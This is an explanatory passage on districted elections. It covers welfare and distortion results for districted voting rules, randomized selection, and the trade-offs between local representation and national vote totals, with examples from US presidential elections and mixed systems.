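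A well-meaning mapmaker can't always fix this problem. In some electorates, the candidate with the highest welfare loses every district under score voting, no matter how the voters are divided into equal districts, because that candidate is a close second everywhere. It is also computationally hard to determine whether any map elects the highest-welfare candidate. But under plurality, a computer can always quickly find equal districts that elect the overall plurality winner.

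*Tight Bounds On the Distortion of Randomized and Deterministic Distributed Voting* (Abam, Kareshki and colleagues, 2025) uses a different model, in which voters and candidates are points in space and voters prefer the nearest candidate. A good voting method keeps the average distance from voters to the winner small. Without districts, the best method without randomness guarantees an average at most three times the smallest possible. When equal districts report only their winners, no such method can guarantee better than seven times the smallest possible average.

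Choosing at random removes most of this loss, though few countries would elect a president that way. If each district adopts the favourite of one randomly chosen voter, and officials then choose one district at random, the expected average is less than three times the smallest possible. The reason is easiest to see when the districts are equal in size, because choosing a random voter from a random district is then the same as choosing a random voter from the whole country, and the district boundaries have no effect.

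### The case for two tiers

One argument for districts is that voters want someone to represent their area. A legislator from a remote region can speak for its interests, and its residents know whom to contact. Aybas and colleagues treat local representation as a separate goal from matching the statewide vote, and no rule can always achieve both. It may be reasonable to accept a parliament that sometimes reverses a narrow popular majority in exchange for local representation. The argument is weaker for a single office such as the presidency, because electors do not represent their states once they have voted. Defenders of the Electoral College can reply that a federation is a union of states as well as of people. That justifies giving the states weight, but it does not justify ignoring the size of each state's majority.

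Reversals can also happen in proportional systems. *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots* (2026) mentions reversals in Cincinnati's city council elections, which used the single transferable vote until 1955. Some countries protect majorities directly. Armenia, for example, guarantees at least 55 of every 101 seats to a party with half of the vote.

Another argument for reporting only winners is that it keeps disputes within districts. Under a national count, officials in a one-party state could add 100,000 false votes to their candidate's total, and a storm that kept people at home in one region would reduce that region's influence. Neither matters if the state reports only its winner and everybody expected that winner. Recounts also stay local. In 1960, the two main candidates were only about 0.2 percentage points apart nationally, and a national count that close could have led to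 recounts in every state.

Reporting only each district's winner protects an election from disputes in safe districts but makes it more vulnerable to disputes in close ones. In the 2000 US presidential election, the dispute stayed in Florida, but it arose only because the state's 537-vote margin decided the presidency. Gore's national lead was about a thousand times larger, so a national count would probably have settled the election without a recount.

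A country can have local representation and still use the vote totals. Germany and New Zealand elect local members and use party vote totals to decide each party's share of the seats. But officials must discard the totals if they want to keep disputes within a district, because once a district's margin counts towards the national result, any error in that margin does too.
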